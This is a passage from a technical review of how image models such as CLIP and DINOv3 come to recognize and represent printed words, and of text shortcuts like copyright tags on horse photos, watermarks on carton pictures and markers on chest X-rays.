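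Pairs that matched only through their text had a utility of −0.89, about as bad as the −0.80 for pairs with the wrong picture. The researchers conclude that text-only pictures do as much harm as wrong labels, but their method weakens the comparison. They wrote the title on a random picture from another collection, so the word "goldfish" might appear across a photograph of a horse. Apart from the added word, such a picture still doesn't match its label. A real book cover with a plain background may do less harm.

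### Reading appears late in training

Park and colleagues saved copies of their CLIP models at 32 evenly spaced points during training to see when reading develops. They trained vision transformers on DataComp-1B, a collection of 1.4 billion image-caption pairs from the web, in three runs that processed 256 million, 640 million and 1.28 billion pairs. They tested whether each copy could match a picture of a written caption with the same caption as text.

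Accuracy on ImageNet rose steadily from the start. Reading accuracy stayed near zero until the models had trained on about 200 million pairs, then rose steeply, regardless of the run. At about the same point, the models began to score a picture of the written caption as a better match for that caption than a picture of the scene it described. Typographic attacks exploit this kind of response.

Park and colleagues also tested 114 publicly available models with different architectures and training data. Reading again appeared abruptly, at around 40% ImageNet accuracy. The researchers suggest that training first improves general recognition of what a picture shows, and that symbol processing develops later, when the loss is lower.

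Some of the abruptness may come from how reading was measured. The correct caption has to rank above the 2,999 others in the test set. Suppose it beats each of them independently with the same probability p. It then comes first with probability p²⁹⁹⁹, which is practically zero for p = 0.99, 5% for p = 0.999 and 74% for p = 0.9999. A model could therefore improve steadily for a long time before its score moved. But ImageNet accuracy also counts only first choices, and it didn't jump. Perhaps ImageNet's pictures vary more in difficulty, so the model gets them right at different times, while captions in clear print become readable at about the same time.

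A network also probably doesn't need to reach 40% accuracy on ImageNet before it can read. The models that Lin and colleagues trained only on pictures with text did best in their test of printed words, with ImageNet accuracies of 13% or less. That test was cruder than Park and colleagues' test, but the result suggests that when a network learns to read depends on the mixture of training pictures. In an ordinary mixture, a network can reduce its loss for a long time by learning to tell dogs from bridges. Telling one book cover from another takes finer detail, and rough distinctions between covers help less when a batch contains hundreds of them.

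### Patterns of words or their meaning

Park and colleagues' models scored below 10% at matching an image of a written caption with a picture of the scene, far worse than at matching it with the same caption as text. They also learned to match it with the scene later, and were still improving at this after a billion training pairs.

Still, 10% is about 300 times better than chance, since guessing among 3,000 scenes would succeed 0.03% of the time. *Disentangling visual and written concepts in CLIP* (2022) describes a similar result with single words. On its own, the part of CLIP that processes pictures matched a picture of the word "playground" with photographs of playgrounds far more often than chance.

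They also found that CLIP could match pictures of nonsense strings with the same strings as text. CLIP is unlikely to have learned these strings as whole shapes from photographs, so this is some of the better evidence that training on captions leads to spelling-based reading. It also means that CLIP can identify a string without attaching any meaning to it.

Vennam, Singh and colleagues (2024), in *Emergence of Text Semantics in CLIP Image Encoders*, make the case that the meaning is there. Like Radford and colleagues, they turned sentences from film reviews into pictures and trained a simple classifier to tell favourable from unfavourable ones, but they used 12 fonts, from Times New Roman to imitations of handwriting. If h is CLIP's representation of a picture, the classifier computes

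softmax(Wh + b)

where training sets the weights W and b. The researchers trained one classifier for each font and tested it on all the others.

The classifiers usually worked about as well in a new font. With one of the two CLIP models in the study, a classifier trained on the plain font Roboto had an F1 score of 0.77 on Roboto, 0.76 on Times New Roman and 0.77 on the handwritten font Cedarville. F1 combines the rates of missed cases and false alarms, and guessing gives about 0.5. Classifiers trained on a few ornate or narrow fonts did worse, at around 0.6. This transfer between fonts is the requirement for reading described in earlier sections, since memorized shapes in Roboto would be little help with handwriting.

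Vennam and colleagues also replaced every letter with the one nine places later in the alphabet, so that "good" always became "pxxm". A classifier could still have learned that "pxxm" indicates a favourable review, if CLIP represented such strings clearly enough. It scored only about 0.6 in the same font and close to chance in others. This shows that the original classifiers depended on real words. The researchers also take it as evidence that those classifiers used the meaning of the text, but CLIP may simply represent familiar words more distinctly than unfamiliar strings, and the classifiers had learned from labelled reviews which words were favourable. Testing them on favourable words absent from their training reviews would separate these explanations better.

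Another of their tests doesn't involve labels. They showed CLIP images of 1,000 written captions and computed how similar its representations of each pair were, then did the same for the captions' text in Llama 3, a language model. They compared the two sets of similarities using a measure called CKA, which is 1 for perfect agreement. Captions printed in Times New Roman scored 0.24, and the part of CLIP that processes typed text scored 0.23. Captions with their letters scrambled scored 0.04. So CLIP's representations of printed captions match Llama 3's about as well as its representations of typed captions do, though neither match is very close.

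These results are compatible with Park and colleagues' low scores because the tests measure different things. A classifier can rely on whatever part of the representation carries the meaning and ignore the rest. Matching by cosine similarity uses the whole representation, including any information about fonts and colours, so a caption in white letters on blue might be closest to a picture of the sea. *CLIP Behaves like a Bag-of-Words Model Cross-modally but not Uni-modally* describes a similar case with objects. CLIP often fails to match a picture with the caption that assigns the right colour to each object, but classifiers trained on its representations can recover which colour belongs to which object.

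Caption-trained networks probably represent some of what printed words mean, but meaning makes up a small part of the representation compared with the words' identity. This also fits the training loss, which rewards matching printed words with typed ones but never compares one picture with another.

### Whether text crowds out objects

Lin and colleagues describe CLIP's reading as a bias that harms what the model should be learning, and Maini and colleagues call text-only pictures wasteful for anyone who wants purely visual features. Both papers show that object recognition improves when such pictures are removed, but the improvement seems to come mainly from freeing up training steps. If a fifth of the pairs match only through their text, a fifth of the training steps teach the network little about what objects look like, so replacing those pairs with photographs is bound to help.

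There is much less evidence that learning to read damages a network's ability to recognize objects. In Maini and colleagues' experiment, pictures with their titles written on them were as useful for training as plain ones. The convolutional networks that Agrawal and Dehaene trained on words also lost almost no accuracy on objects. Both experiments were small, and a network that trains on billions of pairs might behave differently.

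Whether the loss is acceptable depends on what counts as visual content. Both papers mainly measure ImageNet accuracy, and few ImageNet categories depend on print, so a filter that removes text will tend to score well. It could score much worse on shopfronts or medicine boxes. Lin and colleagues acknowledge that logos and slogans convey part of what a picture shows, but they consider watermarks and the name "Emily" on a bag to be distractions.

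A filter like T-MARS can't make this distinction, because it scores a picture with all its text covered. A bottle of birch beer with its label covered fits the caption "root beer" about as well as it fits "birch beer". The filter will probably keep the photograph if the bottle looks enough like a soft drink, and discard it if only the label matched the caption.

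## Whether a network can learn words from images alone

A network trained on images with captions also receives some of the words in its pictures as text. An image-only network receives only pixels, whether they show the word "birch" on a label or the bark of a birch tree, so it isn't obvious why it would learn more about words than what they look like.

### Matching crops and filling gaps

Researchers train image-only networks mainly by crop matching, by filling in hidden parts of pictures, or by a mixture of the two, as with DINOv3. Siméoni and colleagues combined the terms described earlier into this loss for DINOv3's main training phase:

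L = L(crops) + L(hidden patches) + 0.1 × L(spread)

where the last term keeps the representations of different pictures apart.

The crop term works like classification into categories that the network makes up as it goes along. The network compares each crop with about 256,000 learned patterns, called prototypes, and turns the results into probabilities. If the teacher gives prototype k the probability t(k) for one crop, and the student gives it s(k) for another crop of the same picture, the loss for this pair of crops is

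−Σₖ t(k) log s(k)

which is small when the student predicts the teacher's output. The prototypes have no names, and nobody decides what they should stand for.

A masked autoencoder (MAE) learns only by filling in the hidden patches of an image. It predicts their pixels, whereas DINOv3 predicts its teacher's representations of them.

A network can usually match two crops of a root beer bottle by the colour of the glass and the lighting, and it can fill a gap in a word fairly well by continuing the strokes on either side, so neither task requires reading. But recognizing words sometimes helps. Suppose a small crop contains only the word "Ferrari" on a red panel, while a large crop shows the whole car, and the teacher assigns the large crop to a single prototype. If a red panel could equally well belong to 50 prototypes, a student that can't recognize the word has a loss of ln 50, or about 3.9,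 while one that recognizes it can bring the loss close to zero. Few pairs of crops are like this, so training only occasionally rewards recognizing words.

### Signs, logos and products

Early evidence suggested that this reward was too small to matter. Gjølbye and colleagues cite two negative findings on DINOv2, the predecessor of DINOv3. Wang and Ma found that the meaning of words laid over a picture did not affect DINOv2's predictions. *Towards an explainable comparison and alignment of feature embeddings* (2025) found that DINOv2 grouped pictures by what they showed, not by the words written on them.

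Siméoni and colleagues tested both generations on six collections of signs, logos and products, which they describe as text-heavy and notoriously hard for image-only networks. They also tested PE-core, a large caption-trained model. The scores are in per cent:

| Collection | DINOv2 | DINOv3 | PE-core |
|---|---|---|---|
| German traffic signs | 78.2 | 87.5 | 94.8 |
| Logo-2K+ (logos) | 52.9 | 86.0 | 93.2 |
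| FlickrLogos-32 (logos) | 83.6 | 86.3 | 99.0 |
| RP2K (shop products) | 91.4 | 94.7 | 93.1 |
| Products-10K | 70.8 | 74.5 | 80.6 |
| Stanford Online Products | 57.6 | 65.2 | 80.7 |

DINOv3 did better than DINOv2 on all six, by 33 points on Logo-2K+, but PE-core, the caption-trained model, still led on five. These scores are poor evidence about reading because a network can recognize logos and packages as patterns. PE-core's widest lead over DINOv3, 15.5 points, is on Stanford Online Products, which consists largely of products such as chairs, lamps and bicycles. Captions evidently help a network tell similar products apart even when there is little to read.

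DINOv3 is also larger than DINOv2 (6.7 billion parameters versus 1.1 billion) and was trained on different images, so the table can't show which change produced the improvement.

### The same pictures with and without captions

Comparisons of finished models are also hard to interpret because CLIP models usually train on far more pictures than image-only ones, so a better score may come from the extra pictures and not from the captions. Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Data or Language Supervision*, removed this difference by training a CLIP model and a DINO model with the same architecture, a "Base" vision transformer, on the same 10 million pictures for 20 passes each. Only the CLIP model received the captions. With a simple classifier trained on each model's representations, the two were about equally good at recognizing ImageNet's categories, scoring 65.8% for CLIP and 66.4% for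 DINO.

They then connected each model to a language model and trained the combination to answer multiple-choice questions about pictures. On questions that depend on text in the picture, the combination with CLIP got 47.5% right and the one with DINO got 40.0%. On general questions, their scores differed by 0.03 points. Captions therefore helped specifically with text, even though both networks had processed the same lettering.

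When Liu and colleagues switched to a stronger language model, Qwen2, the scores rose to 51.4% and 47.6%, and the gap halved. So DINO's representations had contained more information about the text than the weaker language model could use. On questions about documents and charts, both networks had scored about 33% from the start. Those pictures are full of text, but perhaps neither network could make out small print in a 224-by-224-pixel image.

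A simpler test used pictures of single letters and digits. The average cosine similarity between pictures of different characters was 0.877 for DINO and 0.713 for CLIP, which correspond to angles of about 29 and 45 degrees, so CLIP separates the characters more. For pictures of grids, dots and checks, DINO's average was slightly lower than CLIP's (0.478 against 0.497), so DINO doesn't give higher similarities to all images. A later system may still be able to use the 29-degree difference to tell characters apart. The test is also only weak evidence about whole words.

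Liu and colleagues point out that 10 million pictures is a small number by current standards. In *Scaling Language-Free Visual Representation Learning*, Fan, Tong and colleagues (2025) made a similar comparison with 2 billion web pictures and networks of 1 to 7 billion parameters. They trained their image-only networks, called Web-DINO, with the DINOv2 method. To test each network, they connected it to the language model Llama 3, then trained the language model and a small connecting network on questions about pictures while leaving the vision network unchanged.

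The CLIP models stopped improving at around 3 billion parameters, while the image-only networks kept improving up to 7 billion, especially on questions about text and charts. As the training of the largest Web-DINO increased from 1 billion to 8 billion pictures, its score on text and charts kept rising until it caught up with a CLIP model of the same size, while its scores on other kinds of question levelled off. The caption-trained models of Park and colleagues also learned to read late.

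The final Web-DINO scored 39.4 on text and charts, compared with 37.3 for a large public CLIP model and 21.2 for DINOv2. Larger pictures raised Web-DINO's score to 55.1 after some further training at 518 pixels, although they had barely helped caption-trained models recognize groceries. Low resolution does not explain DINOv2's score, because it was also tested at 518 pixels.

### Training on pictures full of text

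Fan and colleagues suspected that the web pictures themselves were responsible, since many of them contain labels, signs and diagrams. They used another model to sort the collection. It found text in 50.3% of the pictures and classed 1.3% as charts, tables or documents. The researchers trained new 2-billion-parameter networks on each of these subsets, always for 2 billion pictures in total. The 1.3% subset has only about 26 million pictures, so the network went through it some 77 times. These are the scores on four tests that involve text:

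| Network and training pictures | Charts | Mixed text tasks (OCRBench) | Text in photographs | Documents | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP, all pictures with captions | 32.8 | 32.9 | 52.6 | 26.0 | 36.1 |
| Web-DINO, all pictures | 23.3 | 15.6 | 49.2 | 19.0 | 26.8 |
| Web-DINO, pictures with text | 31.4 | 27.3 | 51.3 | 23.0 | 33.2 |
| Web-DINO, charts, tables and documents | 47.5 | 29.4 | 52.8 | 32.0 | 40.4 |

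When both networks trained on the same pictures, CLIP, which also had captions, scored 9.3 points higher than the image-only network. This agrees with Liu and colleagues' finding. Training the image-only network on charts and documents instead raised its score by 13.6 points, putting it ahead of CLIP. Fan and colleagues conclude that the kind of pictures used in training matters more for these tasks than scale or captions alone. However, their experiment doesn't include a CLIP model trained on the same charts and documents, which might have improved just as much.

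Some of the improvement across the four tests may come from skills other than reading words. Charts account for much of it, while the score for text in photographs rose by only 3.6 points. A network that has processed 26 million charts, tables and documents 77 times will have learned a lot about bars, axes and columns, and much of this helps it answer questions about charts without identifying more words.

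Answering questions about text also doesn't require the vision network to identify words by itself. It has to preserve enough detail about the strokes for the language model, which has learned English and trains on such questions, to work out what they spell. Fan and colleagues also trained filling-in (MAE) networks on the web pictures, and at every size these scored higher on text and charts than the crop-matching networks but lower on the other kinds of question. The need for detail would explain the higher scores, since training a network to reconstruct pixels encourages it to keep the exact shapes of letters.

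### Isolating the response to a word

A test of what a vision network has learned about words must therefore leave out the language model. Gjølbye and colleagues compared a network's representations of printed words directly with one another. They used 1,481 words and names and 80 pseudowords, all in lower case, and printed each one on the same 96 photographs. They had checked with a text detector and by eye that the photographs contained no writing. Each photograph had its own font, size, colour and position for the text, so all the words appeared under the same conditions.

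A network's representation of such a picture depends mostly on the photograph. To isolate the contribution of the word, the researchers also made the control pictures described earlier, with scrambled lettering in the same place. Let f(x) be the network's representation of picture x, let xₛ + w be photograph s with the word w printed on it, and let xₛ + w̃ be the same photograph with the scrambled version. The average difference over the 96 photographs is

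d(w) = (1/96) Σₛ [f(xₛ + w) − f(xₛ + w̃)]

This still includes whatever the network does in response to lettering of any kind. The researchers removed that part by subtracting the average over all 1,561 words, names and pseudowords v:

τ(w) = d(w) − (1/1561) Σᵥ d(v)

They call τ(w) the word direction. A two-dimensional example shows why the subtraction matters. If d is (10, 1) for "torch" and (10, −1) for "piano", their cosine similarity is 0.98, so the words look almost identical. If the average over the vocabulary is (10, 0), subtracting it leaves word directions of (0, 1) and (0, −1), which point in opposite directions.

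The shared part is nearly as dominant in real networks. It made up 88% of the squared length of d in the median model and 93% in the largest DINOv2, but only 27% in CLIP-B. Most of the median model's response to a printed word is thus the same for every word, much as if the model were only detecting that text is present. The question is whether the remaining 12% contains anything about meaning.

The researchers measured this for 14 models, with almost 300,000 pictures for each. They checked whether a country's ten nearest neighbours in the whole vocabulary included its capital, and whether a word's ten nearest included its synonym. For 384 common nouns in six categories, such as animals and devices, they counted how many of each noun's ten nearest nouns belonged to the same category. They did the same for 192 brand names from six industries.

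Shared letters could make related words look similar, so the researchers controlled for them. Related pairs had about the same average letter overlap as random pairs of the same length. The researchers also sorted the nouns and brands into four groups by spelling and balanced the categories within each group, so a word's spelling group did not predict its category.

### Countries, capitals and brands

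The two largest DINOv3 models grouped the words by meaning about as well as CLIP-B on several of these measures. All figures are percentages, and the last column comes from a separate test with pictures of objects:

| Model | Nouns of the same category | Brands of the same industry | Capital in nearest ten | Synonym in nearest ten | Named object in nearest ten |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv3-7B | 30.8 | 33.4 | 60.0 | 10.0 | 32.5 |
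| DINOv3-H | 26.9 | 35.1 | 60.0 | 6.0 | 64.5 |
| DINOv3-L | 22.3 | 23.5 | 11.7 | 1.3 | 12.0 |
| DINOv3-B | 19.4 | 18.4 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 1.0 |
| Web-DINO-1B | 18.7 | 16.7 | 0.0 | 0.7 | 2.0 |
| DINOv2-G | 18.1 | 17.3 | 0.0 | 1.3 | 0.5 |
| MAE-H | 18.0 | 18.3 | 1.7 | 0.7 | 0.5 |
| CLIP-B | 29.7 | 34.3 | 55.0 | 20.0 | 85.5 |
| SigLIP2-B | 31.8 | 29.9 | 18.3 | 6.0 | 63.0 |
| Untrained network | 18.3 | 18.3 | 1.7 | 0.7 | 0.5 |
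| Chance | 16.4 | 16.2 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 1.0 |

The nearest words to "germany" were "berlin", "vienna" and "edelweiss" in DINOv3-H, and "meatloaf", "gatorade" and "heineken" in the largest DINOv2. For "petrol", DINOv3-H ranked "gasoline" first and the lookalike "patrol" second, while DINOv3-7B put "patrol" slightly ahead.

The capitals are the clearest result, because a network can't tell from their letters that "germany" and "berlin" belong together. But the lead over CLIP-B means little. There were only 60 countries, so 60% against 55% is a difference of three countries. In the reverse test, from capital to country, the large DINOv3 models did worse than before and CLIP-B did better.

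The difference between the word directions for a country and its capital also points roughly the same way for many countries, as it does in word representations learned from text. But adding this difference to a country's word direction didn't find the capital more often than taking the words with the nearest directions to the country's. The regularity therefore isn't evidence that the network can reason from one pair to another.

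Knowledge of the other relations was weaker. About three of a noun's ten nearest neighbours in DINOv3-7B came from its own category, compared with fewer than two by chance and about seven in language models that received the words as text. Synonyms were harder still, with DINOv3-7B finding 10% of them, CLIP-B 20% and the language models around 70%. The researchers compared all these scores with the untrained network's as well as with chance, because the untrained network had found 33% of the one-edit partners from overlapping pixels alone.

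The last column shows whether a word's direction is close to pictures of the thing it names. Gjølbye and colleagues averaged a network's representations of about 50 ImageNet photographs for each of 1,000 categories and subtracted the average over all the categories. For each of 200 category names, such as "tiger" and "microphone", they ranked the categories by similarity to the name's word direction. DINOv3-H ranked the right category in the top ten for 64.5% of the names, and first for more than half of them. CLIP-B ranked it in the top ten for 85.5%.

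Printed words in the photographs could have inflated these scores, for example if a photograph of a microphone showed "microphone" on its box. The researchers therefore repeated the test using only photographs in which a detector found no text. DINOv3-H scored 65.1% on these, so writing in the test photographs doesn't explain the match.

DINOv3-H and DINOv3-7B aren't independent evidence. Siméoni and colleagues trained only the 7B model by the procedure described above, then trained the smaller DINOv3 models, including DINOv3-H, to reproduce its outputs. Oddly, DINOv3-H was about twice as good as the 7B model at matching words to objects, and Gjølbye and colleagues say they can't explain why.

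The models were also limited in how they handled several words at once. The words "input" and "sound" together suggest a microphone, although neither does so alone. CLIP-B was the only model in which both words clearly helped to move the representation towards "microphone" and away from the alternatives. The DINOv3 results concern single words and show no sign that the model understands phrases or sentences.

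### Nearby objects or nearby words

No one yet knows how a network trained only on images could learn that Berlin goes with Germany. Gjølbye and colleagues discuss two possible explanations. The network might associate a word with the things around it in photographs, as in the Ferrari example. Or it might associate words that people print together, such as "Berlin, Germany" on a postcard or a sticker. One crop of such a picture may contain "Berlin" and another "Germany", and training encourages the network to predict one from the other. The training pictures came mainly from Instagram, where both situations must be common.

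The match between words and objects is easier to explain if the network learns from nearby objects than from neighbouring printed words. For the direction for the word "tiger" to lie close to photographs of tigers, the network needs some link between the lettering and the animal, which a list of animal names wouldn't provide. The relation between country and capital could come from either source. The poor results for synonyms fit learning from neighbouring words quite well, since few posters contain both "petrol" and "gasoline". But learning from nearby objects would also produce those results if each word appears mainly in its own part of the world, on pumps that look different.

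The DINOv3 models also matched concrete synonyms more often than abstract ones, as we would expect if they learned what words mean mainly from nearby objects. The main list of synonyms had 75 concrete words and 75 abstract ones, and a pair counted as a success if either member led to the other. DINOv3-7B succeeded with 17 concrete words and 5 abstract ones, and DINOv3-H with 14 and 3. CLIP-B, which learned from captions that can use abstract words as easily as concrete ones, succeeded with 15 and 17. The numbers are small, though, and concrete words may simply appear in photographs more often.

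A direct test would be to put invented words into the training pictures. Researchers could print "brimp" only next to bicycles, and "florn" and "dask" only next to each other on plain signs, then measure which of these associations the network learned.

Gjølbye and colleagues trained DINOv3-H further on captioned photographs, leaving out any in which the detector found text, so that the network couldn't learn words by matching print to captions. When they measured word directions with only four pictures per word, synonym retrieval rose from about 2% to 11%, or to 8% when the captions were spoken. The same training hardly changed the other nine models they tried, including DINOv2 and MAE. The captions may have made DINOv3-H's existing knowledge of synonyms easier to measure, but the researchers say that it may also have learned new relations.

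### Why size alone isn't the explanation

Within the DINOv3 family, knowledge of meaning depends strongly on model size. The smallest of the four models found no capitals, DINOv3-L found 12%, and the two largest found 60%. All four learned from the same pictures, either directly or through the 7B model, so a small network apparently can't store this knowledge or can't learn it from its teacher.

But a large network can also fail to learn what words mean. Web-DINO-1B and the largest DINOv2 both have more and wider layers than DINOv3-H, yet neither did better than the untrained network on capitals or on matching words to objects. Training on many pictures that contain text isn't enough either, since half of Web-DINO's training pictures did. Web-DINO-1B did learn something about the form of words. It found the plural or base form of 29% of the words tested, compared with 5% for the untrained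 network and over 80% for the two largest DINOv3 models.

Several differences between Web-DINO-1B and DINOv3 remain possible explanations. DINOv3-7B processed about 4.1 billion pictures (a million steps of 4,096 each) before some further refinement, roughly twice as many as Web-DINO-1B. Its pictures came from Instagram rather than the wider web. DINOv3-H is smaller than Web-DINO-1B, but it had a teacher with 6.7 billion parameters.

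Testing the largest Web-DINO, which has 7 billion parameters and was trained on 8 billion pictures, could help to distinguish between these explanations. Gjølbye and colleagues tested only the 1B version. If the 7B model also places "berlin" near "germany", then a large network and long training are probably enough, and the Instagram pictures aren't essential. If it doesn't, something about DINOv3's pictures or training method must be responsible.

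### Whether a network reads only if its task demands it

The DINOv3 results show that a network can learn about the meaning of words even when its task doesn't require it, although the shopfronts and the captions might suggest otherwise. DINOv2 demonstrates that image-only training doesn't require any knowledge of words. In Fan and colleagues' comparison, it scored 86.0% on ImageNet, close to the best caption-trained models, with almost no sign of having learned what words mean. DINOv3 learned a good deal about what words mean from a very similar task.

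The weaker claim that a network learns about words if doing so lowers its loss still holds. For example, recognizing "Ferrari" lowers the loss when another crop shows the car. But almost anything in a picture can help predict the rest of it, so the claim is hard to refute and predicts very little. It doesn't explain why DINOv2 and Web-DINO-1B failed to learn what words mean when they had the same kind of incentive. Predicting whether a network will learn words also requires knowing how often recognizing them lowers the loss on its training images, how long it trains and how much it can store.

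The results also don't show how the DINOv3 models identify the words. The test words were in plain lower-case type, so the models can't have recognized "Ferrari" by its logo. But Instagram contains common words in many typefaces, and a network with 6.7 billion parameters might have memorized the shapes of 1,481 words without learning spelling in general. Nobody has tested whether DINOv3 can tell invented words like "Veltora" and "Veltona" apart in a font it has never encountered.

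## When printed words are the wrong evidence

A recognizer that can use printed words may also use them when it shouldn't. A network that has learned to recognize pharmacies by the word "pharmacy" on their signs may well respond to the same word in an advertisement on the side of a bus. Cases like this help in studying reading because the word and the object suggest different labels, and the network's output shows which had more influence.

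### What makes a cue a shortcut

*Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) defines shortcuts as decision rules that do well on standard tests but fail under harder conditions, such as real use. In its simplest example, a network learns to tell stars from moons. In the training pictures, the stars are always at the top right or bottom left, and the moons at the top left or bottom right. The moons are also smaller, so they contain fewer white pixels. The network could sort these pictures by shape, number of white pixels or position, and each rule would work on new pictures made the same way. The network used position. When the stars and moons could appear elsewhere, it did no better than guessing.

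An overfitted rule works on the training pictures but not on new ones from the same source. A shortcut works on both and fails only on pictures from a different source, where the intended rule would still work. Researchers usually make a test set by splitting one collection at random, so an ordinary test score can't expose a shortcut.

The intended rule depends on what people want from the network. If the task were to report where things are in the picture, position would be the right cue and shape would be the shortcut. *Peel, Don't Whack* (2026) explains that training data alone generally can't identify the shortcut, because two causal accounts can fit the same data but differ on which feature will stay reliable.

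The same printed words can therefore be good evidence for one task and a shortcut for another:

| Picture | Task for which the words are good evidence | Task for which they can be a shortcut |
|---|---|---|
| Root beer bottle refilled with water | Sorting returned bottles by brand | Identifying the drink inside |
| Jacket with a price tag | Finding the price | Recognizing jackets |
| Photograph with a watermark | Finding the owner of the photograph | Identifying what it shows |
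| Apple with a note that says "iPod" | Searching for pictures that contain the word | Naming the object |

A price tag misleads a network only if the training pictures connect it with a category. If all the jackets came from an online shop and all the blankets from people's homes, the tag would predict "jacket" in training but not in a wardrobe. The refilled bottle is harder to judge. Through clear glass, a recognizer could tell water from root beer by the colour, so relying on the label is a shortcut. If the bottle is opaque, the label is the best evidence in the picture, so a wrong answer is bad luck.

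### The tag on the horse pictures

The best-known text shortcut comes from PASCAL VOC 2007, a collection of 9,963 Flickr photographs with 20 kinds of object. About a fifth of the photographs with horses have a copyright tag at the bottom or bottom left. Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues (2019) found in *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn* that a system trained on this collection relied on the tag to recognize horses. The system was a Fisher vector classifier, not a neural network. It measures edges in many small windows, summarizes the measurements in one long list of numbers, and makes a separate yes-or-no decision for each kind of object.

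The researchers used a method that divides the system's output among the pixels of the picture. If f(x) is the score for "horse" and R(p) is the part of it that the method assigns to pixel p, then

f(x) = Σₚ R(p)

and a map of the values R(p) shows which areas contributed most. On some horse pictures, the corner with the tag contributed most. The researchers then changed the pictures to test this. When they removed the tag from a horse picture, the system no longer recognized the horse. When they added the tag to a picture of a sports car on a meadow, the system classified it as a horse.

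Training leads the system to use the tag because it is such a reliable sign of a horse. Suppose that 400 of 10,000 pictures show horses, and that the tag appears on 20% of these and on 0.1% of the rest. Then about 80 horse pictures and 10 others have the tag, so about 89% of the pictures with the tag show a horse. The other 320 horse pictures lack the tag, so the system needs other cues for them. Lapuschkin and colleagues grouped the maps for all the horse pictures by similarity and found four strategies. One relied on the horse and rider, one on wooden hurdles and other things found at riding events, and two on the tag, one in upright pictures and the other in wide pictures.

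The test score did not reveal the problem because the test pictures had the same tags. The Fisher vector classifier had an average precision of 80.5% for horses, almost equal to a deep network's 81.6%, although it trailed the network by 12 points across all 20 kinds of object. According to Lapuschkin and colleagues, the tag had gone unnoticed for almost a decade.

Removing the tag had practically no effect on the deep network. But the network had trained first on ImageNet and then on the 2012 edition of the collection, so its resistance may have come from its training pictures rather than its design. *How Much Can I Trust You?* (2020) describes a deep network, VGG16, trained on the 2007 pictures. In its example, the tag contributed strongly to the answer "horse", even in a cautious version of the map that keeps only what most of the sampled explanations agree on.

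None of this requires much reading. The tag is a small pattern that recurs in roughly the same place, so the classifier could have recognized its shape or merely detected fine print in a corner. Putting other words in the same place would help distinguish these explanations.

### Watermarks on cartons

Researchers tried other words with a similar shortcut in ImageNet. Many training pictures in the category "carton" have a watermark across the middle, in Chinese characters, with the name of a carton factory or a contact person there. *Disentangled Explanations of Neural Network Predictions by Finding Relevant Subspaces* (2022) notes that earlier research had found that VGG16 used this watermark, and that carton pictures also often have a web address or a date in the bottom-right corner.

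Li, Evtimov and colleagues (2022), in *A Whac-A-Mole Dilemma*, measured how widespread the problem is. None of the carton pictures in ImageNet's validation set, which researchers use for testing, has the watermark. ResNet-50, a convolutional network, recognized only 48% of them, compared with 76% of the pictures in all categories. The researchers then put a transparent watermark on every validation picture. It consisted of the Chinese word for "shortcut", written three times, so its content differed from that of the training watermarks. These are the results for some of the networks:

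| Network | Accuracy without watermark (%) | Change with watermark (points) | Change for cartons only (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, trained on labels | 76.1 | −26.7 | +40 |
| ResNet-50, trained on images alone, with labels for the last layer only | 74.6 | −20.7 | +44 |
| Large vision transformer, trained on labels | 79.6 | −6.2 | +34 |
| Masked autoencoder, then trained on labels | 86.9 | −3.5 | +30 |
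| CLIP, large vision transformer | 76.5 | −4.4 | +12 |
| Average of all the networks tested | 78.6 | −10.7 | +26.7 |

The watermark made the networks better at recognizing cartons and worse at almost everything else. Li and colleagues conclude that the watermark's presence matters, not its content, so this is a case of text detection. The network in the second row was first trained on ImageNet's pictures without labels, and then only its last layer learned the categories. After the image-only training, the earlier layers must already have distinguished pictures with such a watermark from those without, or the last layer could not have used the difference.

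CLIP's 12-point increase is weaker evidence than it looks, because it amounts to only six of ImageNet's 50 validation pictures of cartons. The watermark also increased the average probability that CLIP gave to "carton" across all the pictures by just 0.01 percentage points. It seems to have changed CLIP's answer for things that already looked like cartons, but not for unrelated things such as goldfish. Li and colleagues found watermarked cartons in LAION too, so captioned pictures from the web can teach the same association.

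Mistaken "carton" predictions explain only part of ResNet-50's drop in accuracy. Its average probability for "carton" rose by 7.6 percentage points, while its accuracy fell by 26.7. The watermark partly covers the object, which may account for some of the difference. Watermarks also affect other categories, as Bykov, Müller and Höhne (2023) found in *Mark My Words* when they tested 20 networks trained on ImageNet. They added random seven-character strings to 998 pictures, in four versions: Chinese characters, Latin letters, Hindi characters and digits. To measure how well the network's output for each category separated altered pictures from originals, they calculated the probability that the output is higher for a randomly chosen altered picture than for a randomly chosen original. A value of 0.5 means that the output carries no information about the watermark.

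Latin letters, Hindi characters and digits mostly raised the output for categories that naturally contain text, such as "web site" and "book jacket". Chinese characters raised it much more, and for categories that have little to do with text, including "monitor", "broom", "apron" and "safe". In GoogLeNet, 285 of the 1,000 categories were sensitive to Chinese characters. The training pictures of these objects may also have come from sellers' websites. Since the strings were random, the networks can't have recognized them as words. They had learned to detect one script in particular. The dense strokes of Chinese characters, which take up more of the picture than Latin letters of the same size, may have helped.

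Training a network to rely less on one shortcut can make it rely more on another. Li and colleagues tested a ResNet-50 trained on pictures with altered textures, which was meant to make it rely less on texture. The watermark raised this network's accuracy on cartons by 52 points, compared with 40 for the ordinary ResNet-50.

### Markers on chest X-rays

A marker on a medical image can reveal where the image comes from. Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018), in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, used 158,323 chest X-rays from three institutions to test how well convolutional networks trained at some hospitals worked at others. According to Geirhos and colleagues' summary, a network that detected pneumonia successfully at several hospitals did surprisingly badly on scans from new ones. It had learned to identify the hospital system almost perfectly,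 for example from a metal token on a particular hospital's scans.

Knowing which hospital an X-ray came from helps predict pneumonia if the disease is much more common at some hospitals than others. Suppose two hospitals contribute equally many X-rays, and pneumonia is present in 30% of them at one and 2% at the other. A network that identifies the hospital and ignores the lungs can give all X-rays from the first hospital one score and all those from the second a lower one. Given one patient with pneumonia and one without, it would score the sick patient higher in 55% of pairs and tie in 43%, so it would rank 76% of pairs correctly, counting ties as half. What it learned would not help it detect pneumonia at a third hospital.

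Such tokens often have letters marking the left or right side of the body, but a network can tell hospitals apart without identifying the letters if the tokens differ in shape or position from one hospital to another. The networks could also have used other traces of the hospital, so the result doesn't show how much of the error came from the tokens.

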